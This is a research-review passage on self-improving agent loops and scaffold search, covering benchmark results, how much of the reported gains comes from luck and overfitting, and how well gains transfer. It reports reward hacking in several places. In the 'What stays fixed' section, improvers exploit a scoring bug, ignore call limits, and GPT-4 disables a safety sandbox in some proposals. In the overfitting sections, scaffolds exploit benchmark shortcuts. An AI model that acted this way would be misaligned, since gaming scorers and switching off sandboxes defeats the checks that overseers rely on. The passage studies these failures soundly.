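The main experiment covered two domains in the same runs. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. The search used walking, and the held-out test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible, for which jumping works better than standing tall. These are median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations:

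| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with its prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

A coin toss would get about half of the paper decisions right. The initial agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. The lead over the hand-adapted DGM wasn't statistically significant in either domain. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's.

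Still, the editable meta agent did significantly better than the fixed one in both domains. This shows that letting the meta agent change helped, and that the editable version could replace the domain-specific prompt that people had to write for the adapted DGM.

### Measuring the improver with improvement@k

Zhang and colleagues also tested the improver separately from the task agent. Let M be a meta agent, A a starting task agent and k a number of attempts. M generates k new task agents, starting from A and continuing from their descendants, and M itself stays frozen. The measure is

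improvement@k = (best score among the k new agents) − (score of A)

In the experiments, the program chose the agent that scored best on validation tasks and measured its gain on separate test tasks. A larger gain means M is better at producing improvements, if A, the tasks and the search procedure stay the same.

The test domain was grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, where the only possible marks are 0, 1, 6 and 7. None of the earlier runs had used it. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robotics. They chose those whose descendants had improved on them the most, giving less weight to distant descendants, which is close to the idea behind the HGM. Then they set k to 50 and transferred the whole hyperagent or only part of it:

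| Transferred part | improvement@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The transferred meta agents produced good graders in every run, whichever task agent they started from. The initial meta agent failed in all five runs that started from the initial task agent. It produced one good grader, which scored 0.56, in five runs that started from transferred task agents. This is the clearest evidence so far that a loop with a frozen model can get better at producing improvements, and that this ability can carry over to a new kind of task.

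The original DGM scored about zero on improvement@50, with both the initial agent and agents from earlier runs. The agents from earlier runs came from the hand-adapted version, which had done better on paper review and robotics, but for math grading they went back to the DGM's standard prompt, written for coding. The result shows that whatever they had learned didn't transfer to grading. It doesn't show whether the DGM becomes better at improving coding agents, because nobody measured improvement@50 on coding.

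### What the meta agents learned

The initial meta agent tended to change code without first studying the results. Later versions added a routine that read past evaluations, computed success rates and put them into the instructions for the next edit. Some also checked whether an agent gave the same answer almost every time. In one case, the paper-reviewing agent accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After the meta agent detected and corrected this bias, accuracy rose to 63%.

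Several meta agents also built themselves a memory. One recorded that generation 55 had reached 63% on paper review but was too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced at 61%, and that generation 66 had fallen to 52% because it accepted 94% of papers. This meta agent planned to combine the strengths of generations 55 and 64. Other meta agents made large changes while many iterations remained and only cautious ones near the end.

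Most of these useful habits are things a competent engineer would do from the beginning. The initial meta agent had access to the evaluation results but apparently made little use of them. On math grading, its best result when starting from the initial task agent was 0.13, while random valid marks would be right about a quarter of the time, so it never produced a properly working grader in those runs. Much of the 0.63 may therefore come from noticing and fixing a broken output format, a skill that transfers well but only needs to be learned once.

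The measure also counts attempts without accounting for how much computation each one uses. An evolved meta agent may make more model calls per attempt than the initial one, up to a time limit. A 100-iteration run on paper review and robotics used about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for self-modification. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the meta agents using equal amounts of computation, so some of the higher improvement@50 could come from more work per attempt.

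### Runs that build on earlier runs

Going from a poor improver to a competent one is a single step. For improvement to compound, the competent improver would have to produce a still better one, and so on. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They continued running the transferred hyperagents on math grading for 200 iterations, during which the meta agent could still change, and ran the initial hyperagent for 200 iterations as a comparison.

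The runs that started from transferred agents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The transferred agents improved faster at first and the others nearly caught up, which is consistent with transfer providing a head start.

Another comparison gave a similar result. The transferred meta agents reached 0.630 in 50 iterations while frozen. Letting them rewrite themselves and run for four times as many iterations added only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that going from 0.7 to 0.8 is harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1, so the test may fail to detect a better improver. If so, it also can't provide evidence of compounding.

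They also combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that scored 0.670 on the test tasks. After 200 iterations, the best version scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mostly because the new grader was better at recognizing partly correct and nearly correct solutions. It recognized 43 nearly correct solutions, up from 13, but was somewhat worse at recognizing fully correct ones.

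Zhang and colleagues describe their results as compounding across runs, but they also write that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The second, weaker statement fits the data better, because the improvements to the meta agent were real and reusable, but there is no sign that each one made the next come faster.

### An optimizer that remembers

Yusen Hu (2026) tested something similar to the meta agents' memory in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, and found no reliable benefit. Memory may therefore not explain the meta agents' success, even though it seems like an obvious cause.

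Hu started from ACE, a scaffold in which an optimizer keeps a playbook of lessons for the agent. ACE improves the playbook but doesn't make the optimizer better at writing lessons, so Hu gave the optimizer its own lasting memory. The agent attempted each task only once, as it might in a real job where it can't undo a payment and try again. In one of two variants, the optimizer first built up its memory by retrying tasks offline.

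Neither variant reliably beat its baseline on AppWorld, although the tasks there are closely related and use the same simulated apps, which should favor learning from experience. With a smaller model, the optimizer with memory wrote a much longer playbook and the agent did worse.

On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark of tool use, even ordinary ACE gave no consistent improvement over an agent that didn't adapt. Hu then examined 74 tasks that agents often failed and found problems in the benchmark itself in all of them. In 35, the agent had also made an identifiable mistake. Hu chose these tasks for their high failure rates, so they don't show how common such defects are overall. But an optimizer that attributes every failure to the agent will often learn the wrong thing.

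Selection may explain the conflict with *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent that keeps bad notes tends to produce weak children, and the program gradually stops choosing that line. Hu's optimizer had to learn from a single sequence of tasks, with no competing versions to replace it if its notes were poor. Memory may also have contributed little to the hyperagents' results. Zhang and colleagues credit it from reading the agents' code, but they didn't test the agents without it.

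### Improvement without task scores

The DGM and the HGM spend most of their time running new agents on tasks. Ren and colleagues asked whether a coding agent could choose its own improvements without any such results. Their system, ELITE, works like this:

1. A model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It implements each one separately in a copy of the same agent.
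3. Fixed scripts discard versions that don't run or that change forbidden files.
4. The model compares the remaining versions, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them.
5. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the current agent stays.

In one generation, one version reported whether a command had failed, another could read very long outputs, and the combined version did both. The checks test only whether an agent works, so they don't show whether it is better.

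The scores below are averages of three runs for each system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the hours and costs for the DGM and the HGM come from a single run each. Ren and colleagues measured ELITE's scores after the runs had ended:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
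| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

The DGM and the HGM gained 27 to 28 points on the 60 Pro tasks that guided their searches, but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. ELITE gained nearly as much on Pro without using the task results, so those tasks were in effect held out, and it also improved on the other two benchmarks. A variant tested the seven versions on 30 Pro tasks and chose the best. In its single run, the Pro score rose to 91.7, but its scores on the other two benchmarks were both lower than ELITE's. Selecting by task scores seems to have favored edits that suited those tasks.

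ELITE's gains came early in the one run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail. Five of its ten generations produced an accepted update. The first raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four, which the improved agent proposed, added only five points in total, with two drops along the way. Six of the first seven proposals, each tested alone, scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so the starting agent probably had weaknesses that were easy to fix and mattered a lot on these tasks.

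The score rose more evenly when the run started from a stronger scaffold. With Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, the Pro score went from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. This was a single run on 60 tasks, with a standard error of about five points, so the exact shape of the rise means little. The final agent also gained eight points on SWE-bench Verified and six on Polyglot.

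Removing the evaluation makes the loop much faster but removes the means of detecting bad updates. Without the fixed checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on Pro, slightly below the starting agent. ELITE's procedure for proposing, comparing and merging edits never changes, so these results don't test whether the procedure itself improves.

### What stays fixed

All of these systems leave the model's weights alone. They also keep other parts out of the loop's reach:

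| System | What the loop can change | What else stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The whole improver | Tasks, scoring, limits on model calls, and the rule of continuing from the latest improver |
| DGM | The coding agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Tasks, scoring, archive rules, parent selection, and the prompt that chooses the next feature |
| HGM | The coding agent's code | Tasks, scoring, and the rule for judging descendants |
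| DGM-Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Tasks, scoring, number of iterations, and parent selection in the main experiments |
| ELITE | The coding agent's code | The validity checks, the procedure for proposing and merging edits, and the rule of continuing from the latest accepted agent |

Experiments with STOP show why the scoring needs protection. In an early version, an improver returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on model calls, improvers that ignored them scored higher, so the loop selected those. GPT-4 also wrote code that switched off a safety sandbox in 42 of 10,000 proposed improvements, usually with a comment about efficiency. Adding a warning didn't reduce the rate.

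Letting agents rewrite the parent-selection rule is safer, and Zhang and colleagues tried this in a side experiment. The hyperagents started with random selection, and in all five runs they soon wrote a version of the bandit formula that ProTeGi uses to decide which prompts to test. Averaged over paper review and robotics, random selection scored 0.428, the hyperagents' own rules 0.491, and the hand-written rule 0.532. None of the differences were statistically significant. The hyperagents kept adding bonuses for diversity, recent progress and top scores, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this complexity made the rules less reliable than the simple hand-written one.

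## How much of the reported gain is real

Most experiments on these loops compare an optimized scaffold with the one it started from, and the optimized one can score higher without being better designed. The loop may have kept a candidate that scored well by chance. The scaffold may be overfitted, relying on quirks of the search set that don't occur in other tasks. It may also do more work on each task, for example by answering five times and taking a majority vote, which a programmer could set up without any search. A loop can also raise a score by exploiting flaws in the scorer, a risk that grows with the pressure to optimize (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*).

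### How much luck can add

Suppose a loop tries K scaffolds. Scaffold k has a true score μₖ, but the loop sees only a noisy reading of it:

Xₖ = μₖ + εₖ

The error εₖ averages zero, and its typical size is s. The loop keeps the scaffold with the highest reading. That reading is too high by the scaffold's own error, which can't exceed the largest of the K errors. So it is enough to find a limit on the average size of the largest error. Write m for that average. For any positive number λ,

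e^(λm) ≤ average of e^(λ · largest error) ≤ sum of the averages of e^(λεₖ) ≤ K · e^(λ²s²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upward, and the second because one positive term can't exceed the sum of all of them. The third holds for errors that are normally distributed or less spread out. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

m ≤ (ln K)/λ + λs²/2

The right side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K)/s, which gives the result:

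average overstatement ≤ s√(2 ln K)

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu et al., 2026) applies this limit to travel-planning tasks scored from 0 to 1. One pass through its 48 search tasks had an s of 0.023. With 30 candidates, the limit is 0.023 × √(2 × 3.40), or about 0.06, so a loop could report a gain of up to that size even if all 30 scaffolds were equally good. Running each scaffold four times halves s and lowers the limit to 0.03. The number of candidates matters less, since trying 300 instead of 30 raises the limit only to about 0.08.

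The formula gives too high a figure when there are few candidates. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that with four candidates it gives 1.67s, while the average for normally distributed errors is 1.03s. For 30 candidates the average is about 2.0s, or just under five points in the travel-planning example. Luck also matters less when one candidate is clearly better than the rest.

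Tian and colleagues show that a careful search can still find real improvements. They ran every candidate four times, remeasured each accepted scaffold before continuing, and tested the final scaffolds on 72 held-out tasks. On those tasks, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.16 to 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B from 0.32 to 0.44, far more than luck can explain.

### What luck does in real runs

Many published gains are small enough for luck to matter. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a GEPA run that fully validated nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions. The validation score rose by 1.3 points, but luck alone could raise it by about 3.8 points according to the formula, and would typically raise it by 2.6 according to an empirical estimate.

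Hu and Tang measured the effect directly by having Qwen models rewrite their own one-sentence instructions, four versions at a time, and checking the results on 600 questions the loop never used. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The final search-set score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions when the search set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. With 64 questions, luck had added about seven points to the score by the later rounds, and many of the agent experiments above searched on only 60 to 100 tasks.

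Established optimizers have the same problem. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gain by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about six points. Measuring a gain of two or three points therefore takes hundreds of fresh tasks.

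A lucky score can also make search-set scores plateau. Once a lucky candidate becomes the current best, later candidates have to beat its inflated score, so the loop may reject real improvements. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this but couldn't isolate the cause.

Two other studies found inflated scores in searches over agents and scaffolds. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports that single rounds of selection identified improvements about as well as chance, and that most of the gain recorded during the runs disappeared on careful re-evaluation. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that scaffolds for competition mathematics chosen by automated searches, including Meta Agent Search, were less accurate over ten more runs than the searches had reported. The scaffolds also did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while hand-written majority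 votes lost only about 5%.

### Dividing a gain into its sources

Re-running a scaffold corrects for luck but not for overfitting or extra compute. *Harness-Delta Attribution*, published in October 2026, describes a way to separate these two from the rest of the gain. Let H₀ be the starting scaffold and Ĥ the optimized one. An analysis agent builds two more versions, and a person reviews both:

- H₀ scaled: the starting scaffold with as much compute per task as Ĥ, for instance from several attempts and a vote.
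- Ĥ neutral: the optimized scaffold with every detected shortcut removed.

The gain then splits into test-time scaling T (the effect of extra compute), overfitting O, and a residual G:

T = S(H₀ scaled) − S(H₀)

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ neutral)

G = S(Ĥ neutral) − S(H₀ scaled)

The three terms add up to S(Ĥ) − S(H₀). Since the agent may miss some shortcuts, O is a lower limit on overfitting, and G is an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to other tasks. The decomposition has no separate term for selection luck, so some of that can also end up in G.

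For example, Meta-Harness raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 27.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, fixing 13 more of the 48 bugs tested. Overfitting accounted for 23% of the gain (three bugs, or about 6 points), test-time scaling for another 23% (three bugs, or about 6 points), and the residual for 54% (seven bugs, or about 15 points).

The overfitting came from a rule that warned the agent when its fix added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more. The rule was based on fixes in this benchmark usually being short, so it would be bad advice on a project with bugs that need longer fixes. The extra compute came from 1.44 times as many model calls. Much of the remaining gain came from a useful feature that told the agent when an edit command had failed to change any file.

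The researchers applied the method to 25 combinations of framework, benchmark and executor, using Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which optimizes a document of written advice. The search-set gain was statistically significant in 21 of them. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for improvements that generalize. These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Averaging the published shares for each one gives:

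| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. For software work, the main use of these loops so far, the residual is much larger. But two of the five bug-fixing scaffolds, both with a residual of 100%, did worse than their starting scaffolds on held-out bugs. Their gains on the search set were only four and six bugs out of 48, so those gains may have been luck.

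### The program that never called the model

The most extreme overfitting was on ALFWorld, where an agent has to find objects in a simulated home and, for example, heat or clean them. Meta-Harness was optimizing a scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer. The scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503 and its score rose from 0% to 100%, but the new code never called the small model. It looked up where each of 47 objects was likely to be, matched the task description against fixed patterns, and followed a recipe, such as taking an item to the fridge to cool it.

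The same program succeeded on 93.3% of held-out games. That is excellent generalization by the usual standard, but the held-out games follow the same rules and use the same kinds of objects as the search games. Opus 4.8's training data may also have included information about the benchmark. The result is good if the only goal is to win at ALFWorld, but it is no evidence that a scaffold can make a small model more capable, because the small model does nothing.

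LiveMath had a different shortcut. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option stated that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and that option was always right. Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all found this shortcut. Opus 4.8 gained 48.6 points with AHE, and the analysis attributed the entire gain to overfitting. The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions, so the shortcut also works on held-out questions. With Meta-Harness's scaffold, the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71.

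Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, it is ordinary household knowledge that tomatoes are often in the fridge, and a real robot could use it. But the code depends on exact object names and sentence patterns, so small changes to the game could break it.

A common safeguard is to choose the final scaffold by its score on separate validation tasks. When the researchers tried this with Meta-Harness in 16 settings, it improved the held-out score in ten and lowered it in six. Validation selection also can't detect a shortcut that works on the validation tasks too, as the ones on LiveMath did.

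### Spending the same budget on more attempts

A loop may run hundreds of rollouts before it produces a scaffold. Someone with the same budget could skip the search and make more attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used this idea as a matched-budget baseline, a simpler method that gets the same compute and feedback as the loop. In July 2026 they compared four ways to spend a budget of five attempts per task:

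- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement lets each attempt build on a summary of the one before.
- Scaffold evolution runs a version of AHE that revises one shared scaffold after each round of attempts at all the tasks.
- Per-task scaffold revision changes the scaffold separately for each task after every attempt.

They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous version. The scores below are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

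| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Per-task scaffold revision | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without access to the benchmark's tests, the model has to evaluate its own work. In this setting, scaffold evolution scored slightly lower than a single attempt with the initial scaffold, which averaged 68.2. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7. The model's self-evaluation was good enough to pick a better answer from five, but apparently not to decide how its scaffold should change.

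With tests, every method did much better, because the program could return any attempt that passed. Scaffold evolution still came last. The single scaffold it selected averaged 69.7, compared with 67.6 for the initial one. Most of the rise to 79.0 came from having five chances at each task, which parallel sampling provides more directly.

A scaffold needs optimizing only once, while parallel sampling needs five attempts on every new task. If the scaffold carries over to new tasks, the search can be worthwhile even when it does worse than parallel sampling on the tasks used for the search. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran scaffold evolution on 45 tasks, used 10 others to select a scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

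This is evidence against a large reusable gain, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. In this test, AHE also ran for only half as many rounds as its developers had used, with at most half as many attempts per task. HarnessFlow's gains on held-out tasks show that a search can find reusable improvements, although HarnessFlow started from simple scaffolds and used a proposer stronger than its executor.

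### Why long games are an exception

Wang and colleagues got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number a human needs. They started from VISTA, a strong scaffold built for these games, and gave each agent a budget of 2,000 actions. These are the averages over all 25 public games:

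| What the agent could revise during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only its approach to the game (sequential refinement) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| The whole scaffold | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Revising the whole scaffold raised scores by 79% and 81% over sequential refinement. The agents wrote their own tools to compare successive screens, link game states and mark routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

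The advantage was smaller on five strategy and simulation games from EdgeBench, where agents had 12 hours per game. Opus 4.8's average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8, an average relative gain of about 11%. These runs started from Claude Code and Codex, which are already well engineered, so the gains didn't come just from adding standard features to a bare agent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that long games differ from Terminal-Bench in three ways. The games are hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, their rules are unfamiliar, so the agent has to adapt during play, and they give detailed feedback throughout, while a command-line task may only report a pass or fail at the end. On Terminal-Bench, a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve, and many of the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning.

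A tool written in the first hundred moves of a game can also help over the next thousand, but a short task is often finished before a new tool would be useful.

The gain is real in the sense that it remains in a matched-budget comparison. But the agents revised a separate scaffold for each game, and nobody tested whether the tools from one game helped in another. The process is more like taking good notes while learning one game than getting better at games in general. For gains to compound, the tools would have to carry over to other games, or the agents would have to get better at making tools.

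### Re-tests by other teams

Methods often look less impressive when someone else runs them. In August 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, tested Self-Harness, Meta-Harness and a third method, HarnessFix, alongside their own system, HarnessLens. They combined three existing coding agents with four benchmarks, covering customer service in retail and banking, command-line work and database queries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash filled every role. Each search used 30 tasks, and the scores are averages over held-out tasks from the four benchmarks:

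| Coding agent | Start | Self-Harness | Meta-Harness | HarnessFix | HarnessLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 41.8 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.6 | 47.5 |
| Codex | 40.9 | 41.4 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 44.1 |
| Pi | 45.5 | 42.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |

Across a combined 24 comparisons with the starting scaffold, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness scored lower in 12, the same in 6 and higher in 6. The largest loss was about ten points, when Self-Harness halved OpenCode's banking score. If the edits had no effect, wins and losses should be roughly equal, so these results suggest no benefit and possibly some harm. However, the scores often differ by only one or two tasks.

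More testing didn't lead to better results. HarnessFix used at most 300 rollouts and did better than Self-Harness, which could use up to 4,800, and Meta-Harness, which could use up to 660. Xu and colleagues argue that an overall pass rate is a poor way to judge a specific edit. For example, a change to how an agent queries databases may affect three tasks out of 30, and random variation in the results on the other 27 can hide the effect or create a false one.

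HarnessLens instead tests each edit on tasks where it should matter and on others it might break. It then compares the traces to check whether the intended behavior changed, and confirms any improvement on a mostly new batch of tasks. If no edit passes, it returns the original scaffold. It never scored below the original scaffold, but it only tied in five of the 12 combinations. The average gains were 3.1 to 5.7 points on a budget of 200 units, which covered both analysis sessions and rollouts. These results come from the developers' own tests with a single model.

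Nguyen and colleagues found that competing methods tied when given equal budgets. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 134 held-out ALFWorld tasks. The model succeeded on 64.2% of them with the unchanged scaffold, and on the same share with a scaffold whose text GEPA had optimized as a whole. A third version, which divided the text into four parts and optimized each separately, scored 65.7%. But splitting the 64 rollouts four ways left GEPA too few to accept any edit, so all four parts stayed empty. The 1.5-point difference was therefore noise between identical scaffolds.

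The same team did find a real improvement when it spent 32 rollouts on only one part, the rules for checking and correcting actions. The success rate rose by 11.9 points to 76.1%. The agent's new rules were to avoid repeating an action that had no effect, to open closed containers before taking things from them, and to stop when the goal was met. This part was the best of four, but the result would remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons. A second run with twice the budget gained 8.2 points, which was not statistically significant. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the search accepted no edits even when it concentrated on these rules.

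A tie at equal budget can mean either that the search had too little budget to find the one useful change or that no such change existed. The overall scores look the same in both cases.

### Searches designed to carry over

Some researchers accept this criticism and have redesigned the search. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, borrow from regularization, a family of techniques in machine learning that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. RRSI restricts the loop in several ways:

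1. Each candidate may contain only a few separate edits, and the limit falls as the run continues.
2. A critic model rejects edits that mention specific tasks or answers before they get a score.
3. The program runs the starting scaffold repeatedly to measure the noise, and rejects candidates that fall below the best score so far by more than that amount.
4. A candidate that uses more tokens has to gain enough points to justify the cost.
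5. Parts that have stopped producing gains become targets for deletion.

The restrictions lowered the search-set score but improved transfer. In one experiment, researchers ran the search on 120 legal tasks, then tested the scaffold on three other benchmarks of professional work. Claude Opus 4.8 was both proposer and executor.

| Scaffold | Search set | Average on three other benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
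|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Search without restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted search gained three times as much as RRSI on the search set but only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks, and it more than doubled the compute. Meta-Harness had the highest search-set score, 93.0, and gained 0.9 points on the other benchmarks. AHE ended slightly below the starting scaffold on those benchmarks.

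RRSI's largest gain on a search set was 14.1 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same scaffold gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the search never used. The largest gain outside a search set was 4.7 points, from 36.0 to 40.7 on JobBench with Opus 4.8. Even these transferred gains may partly reflect extra compute, since RRSI's scaffold used 55% more tokens than the starting one. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not give the starting scaffold the same budget.

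*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also forbids edits tied to particular tasks. After each failure, its system prompts the executor to describe what made the scaffold hard to use, and keeps only the problems that the trace supports. It optimizes the code and the written guidance separately and then merges them. The search started from a minimal scaffold, which left a lot to add, and raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66% in five rounds. The paper reports that the scaffold also helped on held-out tasks and with other models.

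### When new rules break old successes

Improving an agent that already works well is harder because a change can break tasks it used to solve. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express the problem in a simple formula. Let p be the share of tasks the old scaffold solves, r the share of its failures that the new one fixes, and q the share of its successes that the new one breaks. Then

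change in score = (1 − p)r − pq

The same scaffold edits can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one, because the strong agent has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. If an agent solves a fraction p of its tasks, and the edits fix a fraction r of its failures but break a fraction q of its successes, the score rises only if q is smaller than r(1 − p)/p. When p is 0.5, edits that fix half of the failures can break up to half of the successes before the score falls. When p is 0.9, they can break only about 6%.

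TransHarness compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and turns the difference into a rule with a trigger and some advice. It then replays the trigger on old traces from other tasks and rejects rules that would fire almost everywhere, or more often during successes than failures. The advice is to check the current task's requirements, not to apply a particular fix. The search used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and the tests used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks from different projects.

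In one comparison on DeepSWE, four methods started from the same scaffold, with the same traces and the same DeepSeek model:

| Method | Failures fixed, in points | Successes broken, in points | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

The four fixed about the same number of failures and differed mainly in how much they broke. Meta-Harness gained two points on the tasks used in its search, which would have looked like progress without the second benchmark.

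TransHarness improved all 12 tested combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. With DeepSeek, it reached 76.4% on DeepSWE and 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, above the published scores of GPT-6 Astra in simpler scaffolds. The 95% confidence intervals for DeepSeek's gains on these benchmarks run from −2.4 to 8.8 points and from −1.1 to 12.4 points. Both include zero, so neither gain is certain on its own. But 12 gains out of 12 would be unlikely if the method did nothing, even though the comparisons share models and tasks. Scaffolds built from experience on 25 or 50 search tasks did worse than the original, and only those built from 75 or 100 did better.

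The RRSI and TransHarness results are fairly good evidence that scaffold search can produce gains on new benchmarks, typically of one to five points and occasionally more. But RRSI's average gain on new benchmarks was 3.9 points in its developers' tests and only 0.3 when Xia and colleagues compared it with TransHarness. The tasks and models were different, and few teams tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The TransHarness results also come from its developers, so another team may also find smaller gains.

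## Whether a stronger model is a better optimizer

For gains to compound, a more capable agent has to write better improvements. Suppose an agent of ability c can raise its own ability by g(c) in one run of the loop, and then runs the loop again. Its second gain is

g(c + g(c)) ≈ g(c) + k · g(c) = (1 + k) · g(c)

where k is the slope of g, or how much the gain grows with each extra point of ability. If k is zero, every run gains the same amount at best. If k is positive, each gain is larger than the last, at least until the remaining problems get harder. It is hard to vary the ability of one frozen model, but researchers can compare different models in the role of proposer. Two studies from 2026 did this and got nearly opposite results.

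### Writing updates and using them

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated two abilities that most experiments combine: writing useful updates to a scaffold and making use of them. Let Δ(f, e) be the change in executor f's score when proposer e updates its scaffold. Then

value of e as a proposer = average of Δ(f, e) over three fixed executors

benefit to f as an executor = largest Δ(f, e) over three fixed proposers

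They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified, on MCP-Atlas (500 requests that each require several outside tools) and on SkillsBench (86 tasks from 11 fields). The proposers mainly wrote skills, which are documents describing a procedure that the executor can load when it needs them. On MCP-Atlas they could also edit the prompt and the memory. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Model | Proposer, SWE-bench | Proposer, MCP-Atlas | Proposer, SkillsBench | Executor, SWE-bench | Executor, MCP-Atlas | Executor, SkillsBench |
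|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
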